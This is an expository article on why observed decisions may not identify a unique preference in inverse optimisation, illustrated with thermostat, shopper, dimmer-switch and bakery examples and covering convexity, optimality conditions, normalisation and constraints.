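# Why observed choices may not reveal a unique preference: identifiability and risk consistency in inverse optimisation

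## Inferring preferences from decisions: the basic set-up

Inverse optimisation is a set of mathematical methods for inferring what a decision-maker wants, or what limits they work under, from their decisions. In ordinary optimisation, an analyst writes down an objective, such as a cost to minimise, and some constraints, then computes the best decision. In inverse optimisation, the analyst starts from the decisions and looks for an objective, constraints or both that would make those decisions the best available, or nearly so. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, survey its uses in transport, health care and power systems, where researchers estimate what commuters care about in a route, which goals a medical treatment was chosen to meet, or what they can infer about people from their electricity use.

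Two different preferences may lead to exactly the same decisions in every situation the analyst observes. The analyst then cannot use those decisions to choose between the preferences, and more data of the same kind does not help. This can happen even when each preference leaves only one best decision. A thermostat is a simple example that illustrates most of the ideas.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

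Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, model a person who chooses the temperature setting of an air-conditioned room. A lower setting is more comfortable on a warm day but uses more energy. They write the choice as

minimise θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)² over all x from 70 to 76.

Here x is the setpoint and u the outdoor temperature, both in degrees Fahrenheit. The first term pulls the setpoint towards 76 degrees, a fairly high setting of the kind that energy-saving advice often recommends, and θ₁ is the strength of that pull relative to comfort. The second term is discomfort, which grows as the setpoint moves away from the occupant's preferred temperature, θ₂ + u, where θ₂ is a fixed offset that may be negative. The preferred temperature rises with u because people like a warmer room when it is warmer outside. The limits 70 and 76 match the range of setpoints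 in the study's records.

The analyst knows the form of this expression, the number 76, the two limits and the outdoor temperature on each occasion, but not θ₁ and θ₂, which together make up the parameter θ. The occupant takes both u and θ as given. Aswani and colleagues distinguish the input u, which is known and may vary from one observation to the next, from θ, which is unknown and stays fixed.

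For any θ₁ that is zero or more, the objective is a parabola in x with its lowest point at

(76θ₁ + θ₂ + u) / (1 + θ₁),

a weighted average of 76 and the preferred temperature. If that point lies between 70 and 76, it is the occupant's choice; if not, the occupant chooses the nearer limit. Take θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −10. At 80 degrees outside, the preferred temperature is 70 and the occupant chooses 73, halfway to 76. At 84 degrees the choice is 75. At 90 degrees the formula gives 78, which is out of range, so the occupant stops at 76.

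This is an example of a forward problem, the problem the analyst assumes the decision-maker is solving. The general form is to minimise f(x, u, θ) over the decisions x that satisfy the constraints g(x, u, θ) ≤ 0, where x may be a single number or a list of numbers. The solution set S(u, θ) contains every decision that is optimal for input u and parameter θ. In the thermostat example with θ = (1, −10), S(80, θ) contains only 73.

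The inverse problem is to infer the unknown parameter θ from observed decisions and their inputs. The simplest version requires a perfect fit, meaning that every observed decision is optimal under θ. The values of θ that meet this requirement form the compatible set, which Chan and colleagues call the "inverse-feasible set". If the set contains more than one value, the analyst needs another criterion to choose among them, usually closeness to a prior guess.

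### Convexity, and when the best decision is unique

Whether S(u, θ) contains one decision or many depends on the shape of f as x varies. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A round bowl is convex, and so is a trough with a level floor, where many points tie for lowest. A function is strictly convex if that line lies strictly above the graph everywhere between its two ends, which rules out the level floor. If f is strictly convex in x and the constraints are convex, there is at most one best decision. If two different decisions tied for best, the decision halfway between them would also be allowed and would have a lower value of f, so neither of the two could be best.

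Strong convexity puts a number on the curvature. A function f is strongly convex in x if there is some γ > 0 such that, for all feasible decisions x and y,

f(y, u, θ) ≥ f(x, u, θ) + ∇f(x, u, θ)·(y − x) + (γ/2)‖y − x‖².

Here ∇f is the gradient, the list of slopes of f in each direction of x, and ‖y − x‖ is the ordinary distance between the two decisions. The first two terms on the right describe the tangent to the graph at x. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2018) note in *Data-driven inverse optimization with imperfect information* that with γ = 0 the inequality is plain convexity, which means that the graph never falls below its tangents. With γ > 0, the graph must rise above each tangent by at least the height of a fixed parabola centred where the tangent touches the graph. The function x⁴ is strictly convex but fails this test, because near zero it is flatter than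 any parabola.

The thermostat objective is itself a parabola, so the inequality holds exactly, with γ = 2(1 + θ₁).

What strong convexity buys is a price on mistakes. Let x* be the best decision. A small step from x* towards any other feasible decision y cannot lower the cost, so ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0. Put that into the inequality and what remains is

f(y, u, θ) − f(x*, u, θ) ≥ (γ/2)‖y − x*‖².

Any departure from the optimum raises the cost by an amount that grows at least with the square of the departure. With θ = (1, −10) and 80 degrees outside, the optimal setpoint of 73 has a cost of 18 and a setpoint of 74 has a cost of 20. The difference of 2 equals what the formula gives for γ = 4.

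Strong convexity also keeps the best decision stable. In the thermostat model, one extra degree outdoors moves the chosen setpoint by at most 1/(1 + θ₁) of a degree. One of the linear test problems that Aswani and colleagues use, minimising (θ + u)x over x from −1 to 1, lacks this stability. The best decision is −1 when θ + u is positive and 1 when it is negative, and every x in the interval is optimal when it is zero. When θ + u is close to zero, a tiny change in θ can therefore move the best decision from one end of the interval to the other.

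Strict and strong convexity constrain the curvature of f in x, but not how f varies with θ, the parameter that inverse optimisation estimates.

### Optimality conditions

To infer preferences from a decision, the analyst needs a way to test whether the decision is optimal without comparing it with every alternative. One such test is the first-order optimality condition, ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible y. When the objective f is convex and differentiable and the feasible set is convex, a decision x* satisfies this condition exactly when it is optimal.

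Another test, equivalent under mild regularity assumptions, is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions. They attach to each constraint gⱼ ≤ 0 a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0, which measures how hard the decision presses against that constraint. Besides requiring the decision to be feasible, they require

∇f(x, u, θ) + Σⱼ λⱼ∇gⱼ(x, u, θ) = 0, and λⱼ gⱼ(x, u, θ) = 0 for every j.

The second equation forces a multiplier to zero unless its constraint is active, meaning that it holds with equality at the chosen decision.

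In the thermostat model, this leaves three cases. If the optimal setpoint x is strictly between the limits, no constraint is active and the slope of the objective must be zero, so θ₁(x − 76) + (x − θ₂ − u) = 0. The setpoint 70 is optimal when θ₂ + u ≤ 70 − 6θ₁. The occupant would then choose a lower setpoint if the limit allowed it or, with equality, would choose 70 even without the limit. The setpoint 76 is optimal when θ₂ + u ≥ 76.

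In the forward problem, we fix θ and solve these conditions for x. In the inverse problem, we fix x at its observed value and solve for θ and the multipliers, which is often easier. If the constraints are known and the gradient is linear in θ, possibly with a constant term, as it is for the thermostat, the conditions are linear in the unknowns. Chan and colleagues report a 2005 result by Iyengar and Kang that finding the compatible parameter closest to a prior guess is then a convex problem of a kind that standard software handles well.

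### Noise and the risk Q(θ)

Recorded decisions are rarely exact optima. Aswani and colleagues give three reasons: decisions are measured with error, people fall short of their own best decision (bounded rationality), and the assumed form of the forward problem may be wrong. Below, y denotes a recorded decision and x an optimal one.

Suppose that it is 80 degrees outside on two days, and the occupant sets the thermostat to 72 on one and 74 on the other. Every θ predicts a single setpoint for u = 80, so no θ makes both choices optimal and the compatible set is empty. The analyst has to settle for a good fit, and needs a measure of fit. Aswani and colleagues use the risk,

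Q(θ) = E[ min over x in S(u, θ) of ‖y − x‖² ],

the expected squared distance between a recorded decision and the nearest decision that θ predicts. The expectation E runs over the joint distribution of inputs and recorded decisions. The minimum inside matters only when S(u, θ) contains several decisions, in which case the closest one counts. With a strictly convex objective there is just one, and Q(θ) is the ordinary mean squared error of prediction.

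Nobody knows the joint distribution in practice. The analyst has n recorded pairs (uᵢ, yᵢ) and replaces the expectation with an average over them:

Qₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over xᵢ in S(uᵢ, θ) of ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖².

Suppose the occupant chose 72, 75 and 74 on days with outdoor temperatures of 80, 84 and 90 degrees. The parameter θ = (1, −10) predicts 73, 75 and 76. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, so Qₙ is about 1.67. An occupant with the same θ₂ who did not care about energy, θ = (0, −10), would have chosen 70, 74 and 76. The squared errors are then 4, 1 and 4, and Qₙ is 3, so the first parameter fits these three days better.

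The procedure resembles least-squares regression but is much harder to compute, because the fitted curve is the solution of an optimisation problem and usually has no formula. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising Q is NP-hard even when the forward problem is convex, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The risk has a useful structure when the model is right. Let θ₀ be the true parameter, let the forward problem have a single solution, and let y = S(u, θ₀) + w, where the noise w averages zero and is independent of u. Expanding the square gives

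Q(θ) = E‖S(u, θ₀) − S(u, θ)‖² + E‖w‖²,

since the cross term averages out. The second part is the noise, which no choice of θ can reduce. The first part is zero at θ₀, so the true parameter attains the lowest possible risk. But θ enters the formula only through the decisions it predicts. Whether θ₀ is the *only* parameter with the lowest risk is a separate matter, and the formula leaves it open.

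### From one exact decision to many noisy ones

Geophysicists studied inverse problems before anyone in operations research did. Burton and Toint connected the two fields in the early 1990s with work on seismic waves. They assumed that the waves travel along the fastest path, and sought to reconstruct travel times through the ground from arrival times at observation stations. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, then gave a unified treatment for linear programmes, in which the cost and the constraints are all linear. In their set-up, the analyst has one feasible decision and a prior cost vector c, and looks for the smallest change to c that makes the decision optimal. If one measures the change by the weighted sum of its absolute entries, or by the largest of them, the inverse of a linear programme is also a linear programme.

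Ambiguity was not much of a worry in that setting, because the prior c guides the choice among compatible costs. Some applications also had no unknown costs to discover. In one of Ahuja and Orlin's examples, a planner can choose any road tolls that lead drivers, each taking their own cheapest route, to produce the traffic flow that is best for the whole network.

Estimating a real person's preferences, by contrast, calls for more than one observation. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, used decisions made under several different inputs and wrote the unknown objective as a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance. They then looked for the weights that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions at every observation. They noted that many objectives can be consistent with the same data, and dealt with this through normalisation (for instance, fixing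 one weight at 1) and prior assumptions. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2015) instead relaxed the first-order condition, in a method that extends to equilibria among several decision-makers. Both methods score a parameter by how badly the recorded decisions violate an optimality condition. Aswani and colleagues (journal version 2018) scored it by the distance between recorded and predicted decisions, and treated the estimation as a statistical problem.

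That change brought out two aims that the earlier work had mostly failed to distinguish. An analyst may want to recover the parameter, so that the estimate approaches the true θ₀ as data accumulate (estimation consistency), or to predict decisions, so that the risk of the estimate approaches the lowest that the model allows (risk consistency). Only the first aim requires the model to contain a true parameter. In a simulation by Keshavarz and colleagues, a consumer buys five products according to a utility function built from square roots, and the analyst fits a quadratic utility function to 200 observed purchases. The true function is not quadratic, so the model has no true parameter to recover, yet the fitted function predicts demand on fresh data with a relative error of 6%.

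In the thermostat example, a utility company that wants to forecast tomorrow's setpoint needs only S(u, θ) at tomorrow's temperature, so any θ that yields the right setpoint will do. If the company wants to design a bonus that persuades this occupant to save energy, it needs to know how the occupant trades comfort against energy, which requires the correct θ₁.

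## Why a unique best decision does not imply a unique preference

When the objective is strongly convex in x, each parameter θ leads to exactly one decision for each input, so the map from parameters to decisions is single-valued. Recovering θ from decisions requires a different property. The map must be one-to-one, meaning that different parameters lead to different decisions for at least some of the inputs that occur. Squaring, for example, gives every number exactly one square, but it is not one-to-one because 9 is the square of both 3 and −3. Someone who knows only the square cannot tell which number it came from.

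Strong convexity in x does not determine whether the map from θ to the best decision is one-to-one, which depends on how that decision changes with θ. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) likewise write in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* that, even when the decision is unique, the uniqueness of the parameter depends on a separate condition on the objective's gradients and on the normalisation, regardless of sample size.

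The distinction is easy to miss, because researchers often worry about the opposite problem, a parameter with many best decisions. Dong, Chen and Zeng (2018), in *Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning*, call this "one of the major challenges" of learning an objective that is not strongly convex. Their own method, which revises its estimate after each new decision, assumes strong convexity. When the constraints are known, the assumption gives them a bound on how far the decision can move when the parameter changes from θ to θ′:

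‖S(u, θ) − S(u, θ′)‖ ≤ (2κ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

Here γ is the strong convexity constant, and κ limits how much a change in θ can alter the slopes of f. The bound is useful for prediction because it ensures that a small error in θ causes only a small error in the predicted decision. To recover θ, however, the analyst needs a lower bound on how much a change in θ moves the decision, and strong convexity does not provide one. For a given κ, a larger γ reduces how much the decision can respond to θ, which if anything makes θ slightly harder to recover.

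### Four occupants who choose 74 degrees

Suppose that it is 70 degrees outside and the occupant of the air-conditioned room sets the thermostat to 74. This is between the limits of 70 and 76, so the slope of the objective must be zero there:

θ₁(74 − 76) + (74 − θ₂ − 70) = 0, which gives θ₂ = 4 − 2θ₁.

Every point on this line with θ₁ ≥ 0 makes 74 the single best setpoint. An occupant with θ = (0, 4) does not care about energy and prefers a room at 74 degrees. An occupant with (1, 2) prefers 72 but gives energy and comfort equal weight, and so chooses the midpoint between 72 and 76. With (2, 0), the preferred temperature is 70 and energy counts twice as much as comfort. An occupant with (10, −16) prefers 54 degrees but chooses 74 because energy counts ten times as much as comfort.

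| θ | Preferred temperature when it is 70 outside | Setpoint at 70 outside | Setpoint at 72 outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 74 | 74 | 76 |
| (1, 2) | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| (2, 0) | 70 | 74 | 74.67 |
| (10, −16) | 54 | 74 | 74.18 |

All four objectives are strongly convex, with γ equal to 2, 4, 6 and 22.

More days at 70 degrees do not help distinguish the four parameters. Suppose the occupant chooses 73, 75 and 74 on three such days. Each parameter predicts 74 every time, so each has squared errors of 1, 1 and 0 and a Qₙ of about 0.67. They would tie even after three thousand such days, whatever the occupant chose, because their predictions at 70 degrees are identical.

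A long record does allow an analyst to estimate the setpoint itself accurately. Ahmadi and colleagues study repeated noisy observations of one decision, such as a patient's diet recorded over months. After K observations, the expected distance between their estimate and the true decision is at most 2σ/√K, where σ² is the expected squared size of the noise. If σ is one degree, the expected error after 10,000 days at 70 degrees outside is at most 0.02 degrees. The analyst then knows almost exactly which line θ is on, but not where it is on that line.

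A second outdoor temperature separates the four occupants. For any θ on the line, the setpoint at outdoor temperature u is

74 + (u − 70)/(1 + θ₁),

as long as this stays between the limits. The more the occupant cares about energy, the less the setpoint follows the weather. If the occupant chooses 75 when it is 72 outside, the first-order condition gives a second line, θ₂ = 3 − θ₁, which crosses the first only at (1, 2). Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, state the general rule. When someone with fixed preferences makes decisions in several environments, the compatible set is the intersection of the sets for the separate environments. A new environment can therefore shrink the set but cannot enlarge it.

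The derivatives at θ = (1, 2) lead to the same conclusion. At 70 degrees, a small increase in θ₁ has no first-order effect on the setpoint if θ₂ falls by twice as much. At 72 degrees, θ₂ has to fall by the same amount as θ₁ rises. Every small change in θ therefore has a first-order effect on at least one of the two setpoints. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) gives a similar result for problems in which the decision is a course of action over time. If every small change in the parameter has some first-order effect on the noiseless observations, then no other parameter close to the true one produces the same observations. Parameters further away still might, and ruling those out takes stronger conditions.

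### Scale

An observed decision may not identify the objective even when there is only one objective and no active constraint, although constraints and mixtures of objectives can also cause ambiguity. The simplest case is an unknown scale factor. Minimising a(x − b)² with a > 0 gives x = b, whatever the value of a. An analyst who observes x can therefore recover b but not a, even though a determines the objective's strong convexity constant, 2a.

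Any strictly increasing transformation of an objective preserves its minimisers, as Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out, so f and 2f always have the same minimisers. The functions (x − b)² and (x − b)² + (x − b)⁴ are both strongly convex and lowest at b, but the second rises much faster far from b. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues write down a loss that would compare an estimated objective directly with the true one, but explain that nobody can use it on real data because the analyst sees decisions and not the values that the decision-maker attaches to them. They conclude that the analyst can at best learn the set of best decisions for each input.

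Losing the scale is often harmless. If a person's discomfort has no natural unit, a is just a choice of unit. But if the objective is a cost in dollars, a is the number of dollars the person loses by moving one unit away from b.

### Parameters that offset each other

In the thermostat model, a stronger wish to save energy can offset a taste for a cooler room. A change in the weather distinguishes the two only because θ₁ also affects how strongly the occupant responds to the weather.

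Some offsetting parameters cannot be identified separately, whatever the input. Suppose the occupant wants the room at t + u degrees, where t is a matter of taste, and does not care about energy. The thermostat's sensor reads s degrees too high. The occupant has learned to allow for this, and so minimises (x − t − s − u)² and sets the thermostat to t + s + u. Records from every outdoor temperature would determine the sum t + s, but finding t or s alone would require testing the sensor.

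Parameters that are multiplied together can also remain undetermined when the best decision is unique. In their proof that minimising the risk is NP-hard, Aswani and colleagues use a forward problem with the objective (x − aᵢbⱼcₖ)², where the input determines which a, b and c apply. The objective is strongly convex, and its unique best decision is the product aᵢbⱼcₖ. Doubling every a and halving every b leaves all the products unchanged, so different parameters give the same decisions. The inputs already cover every combination of i, j and k, so collecting more data would not distinguish between these parameters.

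### Inputs that do not vary

A constant input leaves ambiguities that varied inputs would resolve. For example, the best decision for the objective (x − θ₁ − θ₂u)² is x = θ₁ + θ₂u. If u is always 2, the parameter pairs (θ₁, θ₂) = (4, 1) and (0, 3) both predict a decision of 6. Estimating both parameters is in effect fitting a straight line through a single point. Observing the decision at a second value of u would determine both.

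Many applications have no varying input. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) considers linear problems in which neither the cost nor the constraints depend on an input. Part of Aswani and colleagues' identifiability condition requires that different parameters give different solutions for inputs that occur with positive probability. The paper notes that this requirement fails in many of these settings.

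Very small variation is nearly as bad in practice. If the outdoor temperature is sometimes 70 degrees and sometimes 70.2, the thermostat parameters are identifiable in principle. But at 70.2 degrees, (0, 4) predicts a setpoint of 74.2 and (1, 2) predicts 74.1, so with noise of a degree or so, the analyst would need a great many days of data to tell them apart.

### A quadratic objective with known and unknown curvature

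In some models, a single decision is enough. Zheng and colleagues give the example of minimising

½x′Qx − θ′x

with no constraints, where x is a list of quantities and Q is a known, symmetric, positive definite matrix. (Positive definite means that the objective curves upwards in every direction, so it is strongly convex.) The gradient is Qx − θ. Setting it to zero gives θ = Qx, so the analyst recovers θ exactly by multiplying the observed decision by Q.

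Suppose a shopper buys two goods. Each entry of θ is the appeal of the first small amount of one good, minus its usual price. The matrix Q describes how that appeal falls as the shopper buys more, and how each good affects the appeal of the other. If Q has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the shopper buys 1 unit of the first good and 2 of the second, then the only θ that leads to this purchase is (4, 5).

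Strong convexity does help with identification here, because a positive definite matrix always has an inverse, so x = Q⁻¹θ is one-to-one. But this relies on θ entering the objective as a linear term with one free entry for each entry of x. If two unknown numbers entered only through their sum, as taste and sensor error do, the analyst would recover only the sum, however well-behaved Q was. Noise also matters more when the curvature is sharp, because an analyst who averages many noisy purchases and multiplies by Q also multiplies the remaining error by Q.

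Now suppose the analyst does not know Q. The equation θ = Qx still holds, but every positive definite Q has a θ that satisfies it. For simplicity, let both diagonal entries of Q be 2, so that only the off-diagonal entry q is unknown.

| q | θ | Purchase at the usual prices | Purchase after the first good's price rises by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 5) | (1, 2) | (0.8, 2.1) |
| 0 | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | (0.85, 2) |
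| −1 | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (0.8, 1.9) |

At the usual prices, all three shoppers buy the same basket every time, but their preferences are very different. With q = 1, the goods are substitutes, like tea and coffee, so having one makes the other less appealing. With q = 0, having one doesn't change the value of the other. With q = −1, the goods are complements, like coffee and milk. This shopper sees no net benefit in the first good by itself and buys it only because it goes with the second.

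The gap between unknowns and equations grows quickly with the number of goods. For n goods, Q has n(n + 1)/2 unknown entries and θ has n more, while one purchase gives n equations. With ten goods, there are 65 unknowns and 10 equations.

Price changes help identify the preference. The last column of the table shows that when the first good becomes more expensive, purchases of the second rise, stay the same or fall, depending on q. If p is the list of price changes, the shopper buys Q⁻¹(θ − p). As long as the shopper buys some of every good, purchases at the usual prices and under n linearly independent choices of p determine Q and θ completely, including their scale, because the price term is in money.

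Dong and colleagues' experiment on consumer behaviour is close to the favourable case. They simulated a consumer who spends a budget of 40 on ten products, with new random prices between 5 and 25 in each of 1,000 rounds. The consumer's utility was quadratic, and the algorithm learned its linear part, r, accurately from noisy purchases. But the algorithm was given the matrix Q. If it had also needed to learn Q, no purchase could have determined the scale of the utility function, because doubling Q and r together doubles the utility of every basket, and a consumer with the same budget still buys the same things.

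### What normalisation can remove

Normalisation can exclude trivial solutions and fix the scale of the objective, but it does not necessarily make the parameter unique. An objective that is zero everywhere makes every decision optimal, so without some restriction θ = 0 may fit any data perfectly. Dong and colleagues mention normalisation as a way to deal with such trivial solutions. *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization* (2024), which learns quadratic objectives, excludes the all-zero solution by requiring the matrix in the quadratic term to be at least the identity. Setting one coefficient to 1 would fix the scale, but this requirement does not, because doubling an objective that meets it gives another that also meets it.

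But normalisation removes only differences of scale, and parameters can still offset each other. The thermostat model's comfort term has a coefficient of 1, so the objective can't be doubled within the model, yet a whole line of parameters still predicts 74. The three shoppers' matrices likewise all have 2s on the diagonal, and q remains unknown.

An analyst can always force a single answer with a stricter convention, such as requiring θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 in the thermostat model. The only point on the line that satisfies this is (3, −2), which correctly predicts 74 at 70 degrees outside. At 72 degrees it predicts 74.5, while an occupant with θ = (1, 2) would choose 75. So this normalisation is an assumption about the occupant, and quite possibly a false one. A normalisation is harmless when every parameter in the model has a normalised counterpart that predicts the same decisions for every input.

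Ahmadi and colleagues give a linear example in which a standard convention has this effect. The cost is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the constraints are x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁, and the observed decision is (0, 0). Many costs are compatible with this decision, including (2, −1). If the analyst requires the entries of θ to be non-negative and sum to one, only (1, 0) is left. The sum requirement only sets the scale. The non-negativity requirement rules out every compatible cost in which x₂ matters, so the analyst would conclude that someone with cost (2, −1), who wants more of x₂, is indifferent to it.

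A different measure of fit does not solve the problem either, even when it produces a unique estimate. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues propose the suboptimality loss, which is the amount by which the recorded decision's value under the candidate objective exceeds the minimum. Without noise, every compatible parameter has a loss of zero. With noise, the losses can differ even between parameters that predict the same setpoint. Suppose the occupant chooses 73 and 75 on two days when it is 70 degrees outside. The average suboptimality loss is 1 for (0, 4), 2 for (1, 2) and 3 for (2, 0). In general, it is (1 + θ₁) times the mean squared prediction error, so at a constant outdoor temperature the smallest loss is always at θ₁ = 0. The analyst would conclude that the occupant does not care about energy, and would reach the same conclusion about any other occupant whose recorded setpoints varied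 at all.

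## Decisions at a limit, and limits that are themselves unknown

When someone chooses as much of something as they are allowed, the choice doesn't show how much more they would have liked. Suppose a person sets two dimmer switches, each anywhere from 0 (off) to 1 (full brightness), and would ideally like brightnesses of θ₁ and θ₂. The forward problem is to

minimise ½‖x − θ‖² over all x = (x₁, x₂) in the unit square.

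The objective is strongly convex with γ = 1, and the best decision is the point of the square nearest to θ. Each coordinate of that decision equals the matching coordinate of θ if it lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if the coordinate of θ is above 1.

If the person chooses (0.3, 0.4), no constraint is active, so θ must be (0.3, 0.4). The choice (1, 0.4) fixes θ₂ at 0.4, but θ₁ can be any number from 1 upwards. The choice (1, 1) is compatible with every θ whose coordinates are both at least 1, including (1, 1) and (1.2, 30). A person with the first θ is content with the lighting, while a person with the second would like the second lamp thirty times brighter. Normalisation can't distinguish them, because the objective has no free scale factor. Observing more evenings in the same room can't either, because both people always choose (1, 1).

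At the upper limits, the KKT conditions reduce to θ = x + λ, where the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or more. Each multiplier is the amount by which a wish exceeds its limit. The analyst observes x but not λ, so x alone does not determine θ.

Varied inputs may not help if the constraint stays active. In the thermostat model, the occupant chooses the upper limit of 76 degrees whenever θ₂ + u is at least 76, whatever the value of θ₁. With θ₂ = −10, this happens whenever it is at least 86 degrees outside. A record of a hot summer could therefore cover many temperatures and still contain no information about how much the occupant cares about energy.

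### Normal cones and the compatible set

The normal cone describes which wishes the constraints can block at a given decision. Let X be a convex set of feasible decisions. The normal cone at x, written N(x), contains every direction v for which

v·(y − x) ≤ 0 for all y in X.

No move from x to another feasible decision makes any progress in such a direction. A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. In the interior of the unit square, where the person can move in any direction, N(x) contains only the zero vector. At (1, 0.4), N(x) is the half-line of vectors (t, 0) with t ≥ 0, and at the corner (1, 1) it is the quadrant of vectors with no negative entries.

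The first-order optimality condition can now be written as −∇f(x, u, θ) ∈ N(x). Since −∇f points in the direction in which the objective falls fastest, the constraints at an optimum block the direction in which the decision-maker would most like to move. For the dimmer switches, −∇f is θ − x, so the compatible set is the normal cone shifted so that its tip is at x. This gives the point, half-line and quadrant above.

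In many applications the objective is a weighted sum of known functions,

f(x, θ) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₚφₚ(x).

Ahmadi and colleagues describe the compatible set for this case, assuming that f and the constraints are convex and differentiable and that some decision satisfies every constraint strictly. Let Φ(x) be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of φ₁ to φₚ. A parameter θ is compatible with x exactly when −Φ(x)θ belongs to N(x), which restates the KKT conditions for this kind of objective. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the compatible weights form a polytope, which an analyst can explore by linear programming.

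Suppose two people share the room. One wants the brightnesses a, the other wants b, and they settle on the x that minimises θ₁·½‖x − a‖² + θ₂·½‖x − b‖², where the weights sum to one and measure each person's influence. The result is the point of the square nearest to θ₁a + θ₂b. If a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3), the result is (1, 1) for all weights, so we cannot infer from it who has more influence. If a = (2, 0) and b = (1, 0.8), the result is (1, 0.8θ₂), so a setting of (1, 0.4) implies that θ₂ = 0.5, even though the first lamp is at its limit.

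A decision at an active constraint can still determine the weights. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if N(x) is a single half-line and the active constraint has a positive multiplier, the decision determines the weights up to scale exactly when the columns of Φ(x) are linearly independent. These conditions commonly fail, either because there are more weights than decision variables, so the columns cannot be independent, or because the decision is at a corner, where N(x) is wider than a half-line.

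Constraints cause the same trouble in inverse reinforcement learning, where the analyst infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that acts over many steps. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study agents that must respect safety limits. Their framework allows a strictly convex penalty in the agent's objective, which makes the optimal behaviour unique. If the penalty favours random behaviour, as measured by entropy, and there are no safety limits, optimal behaviour determines the reward up to "potential shaping", a family of changes to the reward that never affect which behaviour is optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with safety limits, optimal behaviour generally no longer determines the reward up to potential shaping.

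For example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂ to maximise its average reward plus the entropy of its choices. Without a safety limit, it takes the second action e^(r₂ − r₁) times as often as the first, so the analyst can calculate the difference in reward from its choices. If a rule allows the second action at most three quarters of the time, and the agent takes it exactly that often, the analyst can conclude only that r₂ − r₁ is at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

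### Linear costs

When the objective is linear, the best decision is always at a limit, unless all costs are zero. Suppose a bakery needs at least 10 kg of flour a day and can buy up to 6 kg from each of two mills. It minimises θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the kilograms it buys from each mill and θ₁ and θ₂ are its full costs per kilogram, including the trouble of dealing with each mill, which isn't recorded on invoices. The feasible region is a triangle with corners at (4, 6), (6, 4) and (6, 6).

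If the bakery buys 6 kg from the first mill and 4 kg from the second, its order is compatible with any costs that satisfy θ₂ ≥ 0 and θ₁ ≤ θ₂. The analyst learns that the first mill is no more expensive than the second, but not how much cheaper it is. Costs of (1, 1.01) and (1, 50) lead to the same order.

Ahmadi and colleagues analyse the general case in the November 2026 revision of their paper. They take a bounded feasible region with flat sides and draw the cost vector θ from a distribution with a density, which means roughly that any exact relationship between the costs has probability zero. The forward problem then has a unique solution with probability one, even without strong convexity, and that solution is a vertex, or corner, of the region. Two vertices v and w can tie only if θ·(v − w) = 0, which has probability zero. For the bakery, (6, 4) and (4, 6) tie only if the two mills cost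 exactly the same. Because there are finitely many pairs of vertices, the probability that any pair ties is also zero.

The costs compatible with a vertex form a cone. If the constraints are written as aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ, then x is optimal for exactly those costs θ that are sums of the vectors aᵢ of the active constraints, with non-negative multipliers. At the bakery's order of (6, 4), these vectors are (1, 1), from the 10 kg requirement, and (−1, 0), from the first mill's limit. In a problem with n variables, a vertex has n linearly independent active constraints, so its cone has dimension n. Ahmadi and colleagues also show that the vertex is the *only* best decision exactly when θ is in the interior of the cone, where any small enough change to θ leaves the decision unchanged. In a linear problem with two or more variables, a decision that is uniquely best for one preference is therefore also best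 for others that are not just rescalings of it.

Repeated observations cannot shrink the cone, because it depends only on the vertex. If the bakery places the same order every day for ten years, the analyst has the same cone as on the first day. Requiring non-negative costs that sum to one fixes the scale but still allows any θ₁ from 0 to 0.5.

In some problems that requirement does leave one parameter. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example, with the constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁, only the cost (1, 0) remained for the decision (0, 0). The compatible cone is still two-dimensional, lying between the directions (1, 0) and (1, −1), but it meets the non-negative costs only along the edge through (1, 0). That makes (1, 0) a peculiar answer, because under this cost (0, 0) ties for best with every other feasible decision where x₁ = 0, such as (0, −1).

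A change in the constraints can shrink the compatible set. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (Gupta and Zhang, 2020) combines decisions from several experiments by intersecting their cones. Suppose the second mill improves its flour, so that 1 kg now replaces 1.5 kg of the old flour, and the bakery switches to 1 kg from the first mill and 6 kg from the second. This order is optimal only if θ₂ ≤ 1.5θ₁. If the costs have not changed, the two orders together imply that the first mill's cost per kilogram is at least two thirds of the second's, but no higher than it.

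### Pooling noisy records of one decision

Noise can make a linear problem look impossible to fit. In earlier work on the geometry of such problems, Chan and colleagues point out that a recorded decision strictly inside the feasible region is not optimal for any non-zero cost vector, however close it is to the boundary.

Noise can also hide the ambiguity. As Gupta and Zhang observe, a noisy record of a vertex may end up on one of the flat sides next to it, where the only compatible cost direction is perpendicular to that side. Suppose a clerk logs the bakery's order of (6, 4) as (5.5, 4.3). The nearest feasible order is (5.6, 4.4), on the side where x₁ + x₂ = 10. The only cost direction compatible with that order is (1, 1), so the analyst would conclude that the two mills cost the same. This conclusion is wrong for any bakery with even a slight preference for one mill.

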